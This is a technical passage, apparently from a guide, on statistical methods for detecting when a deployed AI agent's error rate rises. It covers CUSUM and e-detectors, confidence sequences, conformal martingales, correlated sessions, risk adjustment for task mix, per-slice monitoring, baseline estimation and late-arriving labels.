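If the change comes late enough, the delay approaches ln(ARL)/KL divergence, as if the operator had known both rates. Getting close to that limit takes a long record before the change, because a rate between the old and new ones can partly fit both periods. Saha and Ramdas give a formula that accounts for this. For 10,000 tasks at 10% followed by a jump to 20%, and an ARL of 10,000, it predicts a delay of about 320 tasks, compared with 207 from the simple formula with a known baseline. In one of their simulations,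 the rate rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations. A simplified, conservative version of the detector had a median delay of 314 observations, compared with 132 from the simple formula.

A team that already has an acceptable limit should therefore use it. The new detector is more useful for a new agent or task type whose normal performance is unknown.

### A long ARL or a small lifetime risk

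A detector with an ARL of 10,000 tasks will eventually raise a false alarm. A team might prefer a small probability of ever having one. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, no detector can offer both a finite ARL and a lifetime false-alarm probability below 1. If there is any chance that a false alarm never comes, the average wait for one is infinite.

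A long ARL alone does not rule out frequent early false alarms, since a few very long runs can raise the average. With an e-detector that has a threshold of *A*, however, the chance of a false alarm in the first *m* tasks is at most *m*/*A*. For a threshold of 10,000, that is at most 5% in the first 500 tasks.

The gamblers' starting money determines which guarantee holds. If each gambler starts with 1 unit, the method has an ARL guarantee. If the starting amounts of all gamblers, present and future, add up to at most 1 unit, their total wealth is an e-process, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Later gamblers must then start with less, so later changes take longer to detect. In one scheme Saha and Ramdas use, the gambler at task *s* starts with an amount proportional to 1/(*s*(1 + ln *s*)²).

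The table applies the simple delay formula to a rise from 10% to 20%:

| Detector | Change after 1,000 tasks | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gamblers with equal stakes, ARL of 10,000 | 207 | 207 | 207 |
| New gamblers with shrinking stakes, 5% lifetime risk | 328 | 391 | 512 |
| One gambler from launch, 5% lifetime risk | 894 | 8,330 | 826,000 |

Giving each new gambler a smaller starting stake makes a lifetime guarantee practical, whereas a single gambler detects late changes very poorly. Saha and Ramdas prove that if a detector has a lifetime guarantee and works equally well throughout a long period, it must have an extra delay that grows with the logarithm of the period's length.

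If the baseline is unknown, early changes are hard to detect because an agent that deteriorates after a handful of tasks looks much like one that was always bad. Saha and Ramdas give an upper limit on the chance of ever detecting such a change with a lifetime guarantee. For example, if the error rate rises from 10% to 20% after 20 tasks, no detector with a 1% lifetime risk of a false alarm can have more than a 31% chance of detecting the change.

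Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the lifetime guarantee when a false alarm would be unacceptable, and the ARL when occasional false alarms are tolerable. Occasional false alarms are tolerable in most agent monitoring, since an alarm usually leads to a review, after which the detector restarts. A lifetime guarantee covers only the period up to the first alarm, and each restart creates a new risk of a false alarm. The lifetime guarantee makes more sense when an alarm automatically shuts an agent down.

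### Confidence sequences and the running risk

Some teams prefer an estimate of the error rate to a measure of evidence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size, chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each task, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. One way to build it is to have a separate gambler bet against each possible rate. After each task, the interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached 20 units.

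The stronger guarantee makes the intervals wider. For normally distributed data, a formula quoted in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives an interval about 2.1 times as wide as the ordinary one after 1,000 observations.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used confidence sequences to monitor the running risk, the average error rate over the whole period since monitoring began. Their method has three parts:

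1. Before launch, calculate an upper confidence limit for the baseline from a labeled sample, and add a tolerance for deterioration too small to matter.
2. After each task, update a lower confidence limit for the running risk.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

The operator divides the permitted false-alarm probability between the two confidence limits. If the running risk never exceeds the baseline plus the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays within the permitted total. The guarantee holds even if the error rate drifts from task to task, provided that the results are independent. It also accounts for uncertainty about the baseline, which a chart with a fixed 10% limit does not. In simulations, the uncertainty from a baseline sample of 1,000 data points added about 2.5 percentage points to the limit, on top of a tolerance of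 5 percentage points.

The method does not respond to changes that leave performance unharmed. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested for a ten-point rise in its error rate. Blurred images and images with zigzag lines did not consistently cause alarms. Shifted images consistently did, although people would probably find that distortion the mildest of the three.

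The weakness of the running risk is its long memory. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks at a 10% error rate, its rate then jumps to 20%, and the alarm limit is 12%. After *n* more tasks, the running risk is

(1,000 + 0.2*n*) / (10,000 + *n*),

which exceeds 12% only when *n* is greater than 2,500. By then the agent has made 250 more errors than it would have at its old rate. This calculation leaves out the allowance for noise, which delays the alarm further. The wait grows in proportion to the agent's history, so after 100,000 good tasks it is 25,000 tasks.

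The running risk suits an operator who has promised customers an average error rate since launch, because under that promise a long good record offsets a recent bad spell. For the same reason, it is the wrong measure for finding out whether last night's update broke the agent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that also averages over all time steps so far, so it has the same problem.

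As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe Lorden's scheme, which starts a new test at every task. The scheme replaces the lifetime guarantee with an ARL guarantee.

### Reading the record backward

Shekhar and Ramdas compare the recent past with the more distant past. They begin with a simple detector that raises an alarm when two intervals in a confidence sequence no longer overlap. This detector has a lifetime guarantee, but old results dilute new ones, and when a change comes late, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

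Their main detector adds a backward confidence sequence. After each task, it builds a second set of intervals that starts with the latest result and works back toward launch. The forward intervals settle around the old error rate. The first backward intervals use only recent results, so after a jump they settle around the new rate of 20%. The detector raises an alarm when it finds a forward interval and a backward interval that don't overlap.

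If each sequence has an error probability of α, the ARL is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. An ARL of 10,000 therefore requires an α of about 1 in 20,000. Once the good record is long enough to estimate the old rate precisely, the bound on the expected delay no longer grows with the length of that record. To detect only deterioration, the operator can compare the forward upper limit with the backward lower limit.

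The detector needs no preset baseline, and its intervals show roughly how large the change is. But it has to rebuild the backward sequence after every task, which takes a lot of computation on a long record. It also seems to be slower to detect changes than the best alternatives. Saha and Ramdas compared their e-detector with a related method that uses repeated confidence sequences. In simulated bell-curve data, the mean shifted by one standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 1,000, the e-detector took 17.3 observations on average to detect the shift, and the other method took 28.5.

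### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale tests whether the order of the data matters, whereas all the earlier methods monitor a chosen quantity, usually the error rate. If nothing has changed, the latest result is equally likely to have any rank among all the results so far, whatever their distribution, so the operator needs no baseline and no model of the data.

The operator chooses a score for how strange each observation is. The conformal p-value of a new observation is the share of observations so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that they are not. For example, multiplying the wealth by 1.5 − *p* after each observation makes money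 when small p-values are too common. If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

In a stream of errors and successes where errors count as strange and make up 10% of results so far, each new error gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.1, and each success gets one between 0.1 and 1. If the error rate doubles, p-values below 0.1 become twice as common. A gambler who doubles their money when the p-value is below 0.1 and keeps 8/9 of it otherwise is using the same factors as the CUSUM chart. But here the 10% comes from the results so far, so new errors gradually become part of what counts as normal.

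The score can also be something other than an error, such as the length of a request or its distance from earlier requests. The martingale then detects changes in that quantity, whether or not they affect performance. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) reports very strong evidence of change in wine-quality data from a score that ignored the quality labels. Such a monitor could raise an alarm because an agent's customers had started writing in Spanish, even if the agent handled Spanish perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise this objection to using exchangeability tests to decide when to retrain a model.

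Late changes are a problem here too, because a conformal martingale's betting wealth shrinks until the change occurs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the delay of a standard conformal martingale is at least about 9% of the time before the change. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions also exist, and *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) confirms that they are valid. But with a badly matched bet, even their delay can grow with the square root of the ARL instead of its logarithm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas avoid both problems by restarting at every observation, mixing several bets and learning the score from the data. The delay of their method approaches ln(ARL) divided by the KL divergence for late changes. In a simulation with a fixed score, restarting alone cut the delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest changes.

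### Adjusting for a change in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes. The system runs an ordinary conformal martingale on the inputs alone. When this martingale detects a shift, the system estimates how much more common each kind of input has become. It then gives more weight to past cases with the inputs that have become more common when it computes the p-values for a second martingale. If the inputs have changed but the right answers for a given input have not, and the estimate is accurate, the weighted p-values stay evenly spread and the second martingale raises no alarm. An alarm from the second martingale alone suggests that the relationship between inputs and answers has changed, while alarms from both suggest that the inputs have shifted too far to adjust for.

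In a test on medical spending data, the inputs shifted after 500 of 3,000 cases. The shift was harmless, because the model's prediction intervals still contained the true answer at least as often as intended. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised an alarm for severe changes but not for mild ones.

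WATCH was also fast when the relationship between inputs and answers changed. With a lifetime false-alarm probability of 1%, its average delays on three datasets were between 116 and 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. When both methods restarted and had an ARL of 20,000, the gap mostly closed. WATCH had a delay of 102 against 111 on one dataset and 143 against 193 on another, and was about as fast as the other test on the third. So much of the original gap probably came from the running risk's long memory. Prinster and colleagues later found that their main theorem lacked a necessary condition and added it. The correction does not affect the experiments.

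For an agent, the adjustment can also hide a deterioration that users would notice. The earlier agent's error rate doubled from 10% to 20% only because complex requests, on which it fails more often, became more common. A weighted martingale on its errors would give past complex requests more weight, so the new errors would not appear unusual and it would probably not raise an alarm. Although the agent itself had not changed, customers would still see twice as many failures. An e-detector with a 10% limit would raise an alarm but could not identify why the errors had increased.

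## Correlated tasks, a changing task mix and moving baselines

The exact run lengths calculated so far rest on the assumption that task outcomes are independent, but in real traffic, related tasks arrive together. A customer with a corrupt account record may ask an agent for ten things in one session, and the agent may fail at all ten for the same reason. As evidence of a decline in performance, those ten errors are closer to one independent failure than to ten.

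Survey statisticians measure this effect with the design effect. If each session has *m* tasks and the results within a session have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error rate is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent tasks. For sessions of ten tasks with a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.7, so 1,000 tasks are worth only about 270 independent ones. At a 10% error rate, a correlation of 0.3 means that a task has a 37% chance of error if another task in its session has failed.

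A CUSUM that ignores the correlation raises false alarms when errors clump together. Suppose that in 30% of sessions all ten tasks have the same outcome, so that every task fails in 3% of sessions and every task succeeds in 27%, while tasks in the other sessions are independent. The error rate is still 10%, and the correlation is exactly 0.3. The chart adds 6 for each error, subtracts 1 for each success and raises an alarm at 51. Nine errors in a row add 54, so a session in which every task fails sets off an alarm by its ninth task. About one session in 33 is like this, which limits the ARL to about 330 tasks instead of 10,600.

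That pattern is extreme, but milder ones also shorten the ARL. Mousavi and Reynolds's *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* studies streams in which the chance of an error depends only on the previous result, so the correlation fades quickly. The chart had a baseline of 1% and was tuned to detect a rise to 2.5%. Its ARL was about 29,250 observations for independent results and 4,430 when neighboring results had a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice in a log, cut the ARL by more than a third.

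### How much correlation to expect

Little has been published on the correlation in live agent traffic, but benchmark results give some idea of the range. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on two benchmarks whose problems come in groups. In the first, each group consists of math problems that are variants of the same template, and a small model's results within a template had a correlation of about 0.74. The standard deviation of its score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all of them came from ten templates. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only about half the time.

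The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, and the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Teams therefore have to measure the correlation in their own agent's traffic, but they can use an estimate from an earlier version of the agent. Qiu used the results of ten SWE-bench systems to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. For the typical system, the prediction was within 3% if the tasks came from at least two repositories. It was less accurate for individual systems, whose correlations differed.

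### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to score whole sessions. Xie recommends treating the full history of an interaction as the unit of analysis, which fits the betting argument behind e-detectors well. Suppose every session has ten tasks and its score is the share that failed. If sessions are independent of each other, the expected score of the next one is 10% regardless of what happened in earlier sessions or how strongly the tasks within it are correlated. A threshold of 1,000 then guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 sessions, or 10,000 tasks. If sessions vary in length, the operator also has to calculate the baseline by session, because the average share of failures per session can differ from the error rate per task.

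Scoring sessions restores the guarantee but doesn't recover the information lost to correlation. Ten correlated tasks provide about as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, so detecting a modest deterioration takes very roughly 3.7 times as long. The chart also can't be updated until each session ends.

A second repair is to model the dependence. For measurements on a continuous scale, Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe the usual method, which predicts each value from the one before and monitors the prediction errors. For 0/1 results, Mousavi and Reynolds use four scores instead of two, because the evidence in a result depends on the result before it. With a correlation of 0.3 and a rise from 10% to 20%, their formulas give these scores:

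| Previous result | Score for an error | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.693 | −0.078 |
| Error | +0.173 | −0.118 |

An error that follows another error counts only a quarter as much as one that follows a success, because errors tend to repeat even when the agent is working normally.

This chart is usually faster than an ordinary CUSUM with a higher threshold. Mousavi and Reynolds compared the two at a correlation of 0.2, with both ARLs set to about 16,800. The ordinary chart took an average of 1,115 observations to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, and theirs took 897. The ordinary chart was faster only for very large rises, because these produce long runs of errors, which their chart discounts. For agents, "the previous result" should mean the previous one in the same session, because a busy agent's log interleaves sessions from many customers.

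The third repair keeps the ordinary chart and sets its threshold from past logs. The team picks a period when it believes the agent was healthy and builds long artificial streams by drawing whole sessions from it at random. It then raises the threshold until the average wait for an alarm is 10,000 tasks. Drawing single tasks would destroy the correlation and give a threshold that is too low.

The log must also contain enough separate sources. Qiu tried a similar method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of problems. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten math templates, 53% of the time with two code repositories and never with one. A log dominated by two large customers likewise gives a poor estimate of how much customers differ.

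A changing mix of tasks can also produce a high estimated correlation. On a third benchmark, Qiu grouped math problems by subject and difficulty, and the design-effect formula predicted the extra variation fairly well. The extra variation disappeared when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. Changes in the task mix may also explain some of the apparent correlation in live traffic.

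### Adjusting for the task mix

The agent in the earlier example fails on 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, or 10% overall when 80% of tasks are easy. If the mix shifts to half easy and half hard, the overall rate rises to 17.5%. The CUSUM with scores of +6 and −1 would then raise an alarm after about 175 tasks on average, and engineers would look for a fault in the agent and find none.

Surgeons have the same problem, because some of them operate on much sicker patients than others. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved it by giving each patient a separate baseline. A model estimates the patient's risk of death, *p*, before the operation. The chart then tests whether the odds of death, *p*/(1 − *p*), have been multiplied by some factor *R*, often 2. In the compact form given by Steiner and Woodall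 (2016), in *Debate*, the scores are

- ln(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) for a death
- ln(1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) for a survival.

The rest works like any CUSUM. With *R* = 2, the agent's two kinds of task get these scores:

| Task | Baseline error rate | Rate if the odds double | Score for an error | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 9.5% | +0.644 | −0.049 |
| Hard | 30% | 46.2% | +0.431 | −0.262 |

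An error on an easy task adds more to the sum because it is more surprising. While the agent is healthy, the average step is negative for both easy tasks (−0.014) and hard ones (−0.054), so no change in the mix can make the sum drift upward.

The Shiryaev–Roberts proof also applies here. The average likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for each task type, easy or hard, so a CUSUM threshold of ln 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 for any mix, even one that keeps changing. The guarantee requires correct baselines for each type and results that are otherwise independent.

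An operator who calibrates a lower threshold to detect changes sooner loses that protection, because the exact ARL depends on the task mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, calculated false-alarm rates for more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data. In some of them, a change in the patient mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms, even though the chart adjusted for risk. Mixes with lower average risk tended to produce more false alarms.

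Steiner and colleagues tested their chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British center, using the first two years of data to fit the risk model. The estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest. An unadjusted chart signaled that trainee surgeons were doing unusually well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after adjusting for patient risk. The trainees had been given the straightforward cases, and if serious trouble arose, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record.

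For an agent, the risk model can be a table of error rates by task type, or a regression on features such as the language and length of the request. The features must be known before the agent starts work. The number of tool calls would be a bad choice, because a faulty agent may make more of them, and its tasks would then look harder than they are. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who contributes a subjective judgment of risk can similarly inflate it and appear to perform better than expected. If a model sorts an agent's tasks by difficulty, the team should keep that model fixed when updating the agent.

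### Why keep the raw chart as well

Like WATCH's weighted martingale, an adjusted chart does not raise an alarm when customers see more failures because requests have become harder. The raw chart detects this increase, which the operator may still need to address by improving the agent, adding human reviewers or no longer accepting some requests.

The raw chart can also miss a fault. Suppose the agent's odds of error double just as it stops receiving hard requests. The overall error rate becomes 9.5%, slightly below its old level, so only the adjusted chart shows the deterioration. An alarm on the raw chart alone therefore suggests that the tasks have changed, while an alarm on the adjusted chart alone suggests a fault masked by easier tasks. Both interpretations depend on a good risk model. A new type of task has no baseline, so the team should track it separately until there are enough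 results to set one.

The adjusted sum is hard to read on a dashboard. Hospitals often plot a running total of expected deaths minus actual deaths instead, which is easy to follow. However, a surgeon can build up credit during a good period that offsets later deaths. Steiner and Woodall compared the two charts on simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate who then lost six patients in a row. Just after those deaths, the risk-adjusted CUSUM was over its limit in every run, but the running total was over its limit in only 32% of runs. They recommend displaying the running total and using the CUSUM in the background to generate alarms. This approach would also suit a team monitoring agents.

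### Watching many slices

Some faults affect only part of an agent's traffic, as several did in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Suppose the traffic divides into 20 equal slices, such as task types, each with a 10% error rate. If a broken tool raises the rate in one slice to 30%, the overall rate rises only to 11%.

At first sight, 20 charts should produce 20 times as many false alarms as one. But each slice chart reads only a twentieth of the tasks. If its ARL is 10,000 of its own tasks, it gives a false alarm once per 200,000 tasks overall, and the 20 charts together give one per 10,000. A single chart on the total with an ARL of 10,000 has the same false-alarm rate. The simple formula, ln(ARL) divided by the KL divergence, then gives these delays, counted in tasks across all slices:

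| Fault | One chart on the total | 20 slice charts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% in one slice | about 17,000 | about 1,200 |
| 10% to 20% in every slice | about 210 | up to 4,100 |

For the broken tool, the slice chart needs about 60 tasks from its own slice, or 1,200 in all, to detect the fault. The formula does not apply to the total chart here, because the figure it gives is longer than that chart's own ARL and a false alarm would normally come first. More exact calculations give about 800 tasks for the slice charts and around 4,000 for the CUSUM with scores of +6 and −1 on the total. Since that CUSUM also raises a false alarm every 10,600 tasks, it is practically useless for this fault.

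The second row shows the opposite case, a fault that affects every slice. Such a fault is much easier to detect in the total, because each slice chart contains only a small part of the evidence. The first of the 20 slice alarms will usually come sooner than 4,100 tasks, but still much later than the alarm on the total. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) proves that even the best possible delay depends on the share of streams that change.

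An operator who does not know which kind of fault to expect can run both the total chart and the set of slice charts. If each is set to give one false alarm per 20,000 tasks, the combined rate stays at one per 10,000. By the formula, this adds only about 16 tasks to the delay for the general fault and 90 to the delay for the broken tool.

Small slices still collect data slowly. If a customer accounts for 1% of traffic, it takes about 6,000 tasks overall to collect 60 of that customer's. Splitting traffic more finely makes each fault stand out more but leaves less data in each slice, so it makes sense to split by attributes that faults are likely to depend on, such as tool, software version and task type.

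*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) distinguishes between detecting a single change that affects one or more streams and detecting separate changes in individual streams. The first needs only one alarm for the whole system, while the second also requires the operator to identify which streams have changed. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) finds that a system-wide alarm can come sooner, because it can combine weak evidence from many streams without identifying which ones changed.

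They also show that operators cannot control errors in such a list by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. Scientists often use this limit when they test many hypotheses, but a detector with a finite ARL will eventually raise an alarm even if no slice ever changes, and every slice named in that first alarm is then a false discovery. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the limit on the error rate grow in proportion to the expected length of monitoring before a report.

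Their main method keeps one e-detector for each slice and lowers the threshold when several slices show signs of a decline together. In the example, a slice flagged alone must reach a threshold of 10,000, the same as before, but five slices can all be flagged once each has reached 2,000. The slices need not be independent, which matters because one provider outage can affect many of them at once. However, each e-detector must remain valid for an observer who can see the results from all the slices.

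### Errors in the baseline

All these charts compare the agent with an estimated baseline. If a team counts 50 errors in 500 tasks, its estimate of 10% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points when the tasks are independent and 2.6 points with the session correlation from the first example. If the true rate was 12% all along, the CUSUM with scores of +6 and −1 gives a false alarm every 1,750 tasks instead of every 10,600. If the true rate was below 10%, false alarms are rarer but real deteriorations take longer to detect.

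*Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance* (Jones and Steiner, 2012) drew 1,000 baseline samples from the heart surgery data, each with about 50 deaths, and used each sample to design a chart with an intended ARL of 1,000 patients. The true ARLs ranged from 564 to 1,420. With about 250 deaths per sample, the standard deviation of the true ARLs fell from 132 to 57. Most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate, and little came from the details of the risk model. Estimation error may have a larger effect in practice, because the study appears to have included it in the threshold but scored patients by their true risks.

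Their remedy is to resample the baseline data many times, find the threshold each sample requires for the intended ARL, and choose one high enough for 95% of the samples. The higher threshold delays detection, but the added delay shrinks as the baseline grows. A team with correlated traffic should resample whole sessions.

The number of errors in the baseline period is a better guide to whether it is long enough than the number of weeks. Cloud providers tend to give the period in weeks, and AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four. If tasks are independent, two weeks at 500 tasks a day provide 7,000 tasks, and the estimated error rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. At 20 tasks a day, two weeks provide 280 tasks and the standard error is 1.8 points, which is too imprecise for a chart meant to detect a rise of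 a few points.

### Planned updates

A team that ships a new prompt knows when any resulting change in performance would begin, so it can compare the two versions directly instead of searching through every possible starting time.

A staged release does this on live traffic. The team sends a random share of sessions to the new version and the rest to the old one over the same days, so that a shift in the task mix or a failing outside service affects both. If the error rates are 10% and 20%, about 200 independent tasks per version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With sessions of ten correlated tasks, the number is closer to 730 tasks per version. A team that wants to check the results daily and stop early needs a sequential test, because repeating a 5% test each day raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

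Running both versions on the same bank of tasks removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty, but results on similar tasks can still be correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of similarly ranked models on a large set of exam questions from 14 subjects. Within a subject, the differences between two models' results typically had a correlation of only 0.001. Because each subject had about 859 questions, even this small correlation nearly doubled the number of questions needed. For one pair, whose difference lay mostly in particular subjects, the number needed rose by a factor of 31.5. A new agent version that is better at refunds and worse at bookings would cause the same problem, and comparing the versions by slice would show the change more clearly than comparing their totals.

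Once the team accepts the new version, it should restart the detector with a baseline from that version. Otherwise, if an update lowers the error rate from 10% to 6%, a later fault could raise it back to 10% without being detected. The change-point chart is still needed to detect changes the team did not schedule, including unannounced updates by a provider.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline is a single reference period against which the agent is compared for as long as monitoring lasts. A rolling baseline uses only recent results, such as those from the past month. AWS recommends rolling baselines, updated weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It argues that a baseline fixed at launch will eventually make every day look abnormal, but it reports no test of its advice.

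*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* describes a simulation in which five agents asked each other questions and stored the answers in memory. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The chart tracked one number summarizing how the group's answers at one step differed from those at other steps. With fixed limits set from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits based on the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms. However, these rolling limits also shifted with slow changes, so the chart could fail to detect them. Steiner and colleagues had pointed out the same risk in surgical charts with continually updated baselines.

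There is less reason to use rolling limits when the chart tracks errors. The simulated chart responded to any change in the answers, good or bad, whereas a one-sided error chart does not raise an alarm when an agent learns something and fails less often. A fixed limit can also be set to match a promise, such as an error rate of no more than 10%, that should not be loosened because recent months were poor.

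The baseline does need updating when an agent improves, since an agent that now fails on 5% of tasks could double its error rate without crossing a 10% limit. Steiner and colleagues run a second CUSUM that detects falls in the death rate, and re-estimate the baseline when it signals. Jones and Steiner add that an updated baseline should include only data from periods of normal performance. For an agent's error rate, a sensible policy is to lower the baseline after a confirmed improvement and to raise it only when someone has found out why errors increased and decided to accept the new level.

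## Labels that arrive late or for only a few tasks

The delays calculated so far assume that the operator learns each result as soon as the task ends. This is nearly true for a coding agent whose work is tested automatically right away. For many other agents, a checked label (a verdict from a source treated as correct, such as an expert or a confirmed outcome) takes days and costs money. The operator may discover a wrong refund only when the accounts close, and an expert may have time to read only 20 transcripts a day.

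Late or scarce labels slow a detector down, but its false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the tasks that get labels are chosen at random. If a task's result affects whether or when its label arrives, however, the detector can raise alarms about a healthy agent and miss a failing one.

### The cost of late and scarce labels

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and its error rate rises from 10% to 20%. A detector with an ARL of 10,000 needs about 207 results to detect the rise, according to the simple formula.

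| Labels | Time to the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, at once | 5 hours | 21 |
| Every task, after seven days | 7.2 days | about 720 |
| 2% of tasks, at once | 10.4 days | about 1,000 |
| 2% of tasks, after seven days | 17.4 days | about 1,700 |

The size of the change determines whether the lag or the shortage of labels delays detection more. A rise to 50% takes 18 labels to detect, or less than a day at 20 labels a day, so nearly all of the wait comes from the seven-day lag. A rise to 15% takes 753 labels, or 38 days, so the lag adds comparatively little. It therefore makes more sense to pay for faster labels if a team fears sudden breakage, and for more labels if it fears a slow decline.

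A lower threshold is also practical when labels are scarce. At 20 labels a day, an ARL of 10,000 labels means one false alarm every 500 days, which is stricter than most teams need. An ARL of 1,000 labels still means only one every 50 days, and the alarm for a real change comes 52 labels, or 2.6 days, sooner.

Late labels also cause problems after a repair. If the team rolls back a bad update, the labels that arrive over the next seven days are still for tasks that the bad version handled. The team should record each result under the date of its task and start the new chart at the first task after the rollback.

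### When failures arrive before successes

Customers often report a failure within a day, while a success counts as confirmed only after two weeks without a complaint. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails on 10% of them, each day's labels include 100 failures from the day before and 900 successes from two weeks earlier. The share of failures among these labels matches the agent's 10% error rate, but only because traffic is steady.

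If either traffic or the error rate doubles while the other stays the same, the next day's labels contain 200 failures and still only 900 successes, an apparent error rate of 18%. The two cases look identical for almost two weeks. If the error rate doubles while traffic halves, the apparent error rate stays at 10% and the fault does not show in the labels.

Sorting the labels by task date does not solve this. Among tasks from the past 30 days, the team would have labels for all 3,000 failures but only 15,300 of the 27,000 successes, so the error rate would appear to be 16%. Among tasks from the past week, every label would be a failure.

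One remedy is to wait until all the labels for a period have arrived, which here delays every detection by two weeks. The other is to compare the failures reported so far with the number that would have been reported by now if the agent were healthy. Epidemiologists have long used the second approach because laboratory reports arrive over weeks.

Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays*, add up the cases reported so far for the current week and a few earlier weeks. They multiply each week's expected count by the share of that week's reports that would normally have arrived by now, and raise an alarm if the reported total exceeds the sum of these adjusted counts by too much.

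The same calculation works for an agent. Suppose it normally makes 100 errors a day, and customers report 40% of them within one day, 70% within two and 90% within three. The team should then have received 40 + 70 + 90 = 200 reports of errors made in the past three days, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the error rate doubled yesterday, the expected total is 240. If it doubled the day before yesterday and stayed there, the expected total is 310, which would almost never occur by chance at the normal error rate. The team therefore has strong evidence in two days instead of two weeks. If traffic varies, the expected numbers should scale with the number of tasks started each day.

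Adding up more periods makes detection more likely but can delay it. Noufaily and colleagues give an example in which 15% of reports arrive in the same week and an outbreak doubles cases from ten a week to twenty. A test on the current week alone had a 22% chance of detecting the outbreak in its first week. Adding the previous two weeks gave a 96% chance of detecting it by its third week. Adding the previous four weeks made detection nearly certain, but the average delay grew from 1.4 weeks to 1.9 because older, normal weeks diluted the early signal.

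### Does modeling the delay work?

England's norovirus statistics use the waiting approach, leaving out the latest week because its reports are incomplete. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting methods*, tested alternatives on data from the winter of 2023–24. Predicting that each day's count would match the count a week earlier gave an average error of 7.7 cases a day. A model that discarded the incomplete week and forecast it from older data was only slightly better, with an error of 7.2. Two models that corrected the partial reports for the delay had errors of 3.4 and 4.1.

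An alarm that ignores reporting delays can miss most real changes. Ohio's COVID-19 alert system looked for five consecutive days of rising averages, although the counts for the most recent days were always incomplete. In *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance*, Kline, Hyder and colleagues (2021) found that this rule caught only 20% of the counties where cases were really rising and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. A model that accounted for the delay caught 46% and wrongly flagged 7%.

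The correction assumes that reporting speed stays the same. In one January week when early reports were unusually low, both of Mellor's delay models underestimated the true count, while the forecast that ignored partial reports was unaffected. Noufaily and colleagues simulated reporting that gradually sped up, with the chance of an outstanding report coming in rising by 15% over a year. The weekly false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 1.8% for a disease with 100 cases a week and hardly changed for rarer ones. Small changes in reporting speed are easier to detect in large counts, so agents that handle many tasks are more prone to these false alarms.

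The event that the monitor should detect may also change the reporting speed. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) notes that a busy season can shorten delays, because doctors are alert, or lengthen them, because clinics are overloaded. A bad agent update could likewise overload the reviewers and delay labels just when the team needs them. To notice this, the team has to store each label's arrival date as well as its value. It can then check what share of labels usually arrives within one day, two days and so on, and whether that share has changed.

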